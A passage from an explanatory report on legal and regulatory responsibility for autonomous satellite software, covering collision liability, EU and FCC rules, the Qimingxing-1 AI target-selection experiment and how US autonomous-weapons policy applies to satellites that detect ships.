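| The warning came too late | Whether an operator withheld its plans or relied on a single source of data |

The DART accident is a useful model of how people can be responsible for what autonomous software does, even though the Convention did not apply to it. The software chose the movements that led DART to collide with MUBLCOM, but investigators traced those movements to mistakes people had made before launch.

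There may be no fault if engineers test their software thoroughly, share every plan and follow the usual threshold, but the software responds to a rare combination of events in a way that no careful engineer would have foreseen. The owner of the other satellite would then bear its own loss. One could argue that it is careless to fly software near other satellites without limiting what it can do in unforeseen situations. Another option is to make countries pay for damage in orbit without proof of fault, as they already must for damage on the ground. That would spare victims a difficult investigation, but it would require a way to decide which satellite caused the damage when both had moved.

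Even where someone was at fault, a claimant would need evidence held by the operator to prove it: the warnings the satellite had received, the alternatives its software had evaluated and the version of the software it was running. On EO-1, the standard reports left out the rejected options. If a satellite manoeuvres near others, similar gaps in its records could determine who pays for any damage.

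### Proposed and existing rules in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. As proposed, it would apply from 2030, including to foreign operators that offer space services in the EU. Operators would need authorisation and a subscription to a collision avoidance service. The duties would fall on the operator whether a person or a program chose a manoeuvre.

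The FCC's 2020 rules on space debris take a similar approach. An applicant for a satellite licence must certify that it will assess any collision warning and reduce the risk if necessary. Suitable steps include contacting the other operator and sharing the satellite's predicted path. The certification does not distinguish between people and software. In October 2025, the FCC proposed replacing the part of its rules that contains this requirement.

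Individual licences can impose more specific duties. In its filing, SpaceX responds to conditions based on commitments it had offered, including one to report every case in which a satellite fails to reduce a collision risk as intended. Requiring all operators to report such failures would let regulators compare fleets. SpaceX itself asks for a general rule of this kind, partly on the self-interested but sound argument that publishing its own figures makes Starlink look riskier than rivals that publish nothing.

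### Qimingxing-1 and the choice of targets

A satellite can affect another country without going near that country's satellites. In April 2023, Chen's *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* reported that researchers at Wuhan University had let an AI system direct a small imaging satellite, Qimingxing 1 (also known as Taimeng-1), for 24 hours. The AI reportedly chose several places to observe without any human instruction, including Patna in India and the Japanese port of Osaka.

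The AI ran on the ground, so this was not onboard autonomy. It resembled EO-1's sensorweb, in which programs on the ground ordered images without a person approving each one. Charles Clancy of the American research organisation MITRE told Fox News that every major company operates satellites with some automation, and that the code may be on the satellite or on the ground.

Patna is home to an Indian regiment that clashed with Chinese troops in 2020, and US Navy ships sometimes visit Osaka. Chen mentions both connections but reports no explanation from the researchers for the AI's choice of these cities. The AI may have had no information about either connection.

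A Wuhan University paper, *Semantic Description Driven Autonomous Mission Planning Method for QMX-1*, offers a more ordinary explanation. It describes a way to use Qimingxing-1 when no customer has requested an image. The researchers built a database of places around the world and the kinds of data each calls for, and the planner then picked "high-value" targets. The experiment probably used this method, though neither account confirms it. If so, people had largely determined the choices by deciding what to put in the database and what made a target valuable.

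To establish responsibility, a country that objects to the images could ask who set the values the planner used, rather than try to infer the AI's intent. Records of the database and the planner's scores would be much better evidence of this than a statement that no human intervened.

International law gives such a country little ground for objecting to the photograph itself. The Outer Space Treaty leaves space open to all countries, and satellites routinely photograph foreign territory without permission. The United Nations' 1986 principles on remote sensing give the photographed country access to the data on reasonable terms, but they are not binding, and they cover imaging for natural resources, land use and environmental protection, not spying. The law would treat a picture of Patna much the same whether an officer or a program had ordered it.

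### When a satellite only detects and reports

An image can also lead to an attack. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

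The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not normally cover a satellite that only finds ships and reports them, but this depends on what happens to the report.

| Use of the satellite's report | How the directive would probably apply |
|---|---|
| An analyst uses it to track shipping | It would not apply |
| An operator uses it to select a target for a guided weapon | It would cover the weapon, but not necessarily the satellite |
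| A weapon uses it to select and attack a target without further human intervention | It would cover the weapon as an autonomous system, probably including the software that supplies the target |

In the middle case, a person makes the decision but may know little beyond what the satellite has reported. Ubotica's messages about ships, for example, are about 200 bytes long. If the software has mistaken a fishing boat for a warship, an operator who sees only the label and position cannot tell. The directive requires realistic testing of weapon systems, but those tests might not cover a detector on a separate satellite, even though the attack depends on it. The laws of war still require the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target, which could mean requesting the image or checking with another sensor.

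The directive is also a policy of one government department, so it does not bind a commercial satellite company or another country's armed forces. A company that sells ship detections may not know which customers will use them to aim weapons.
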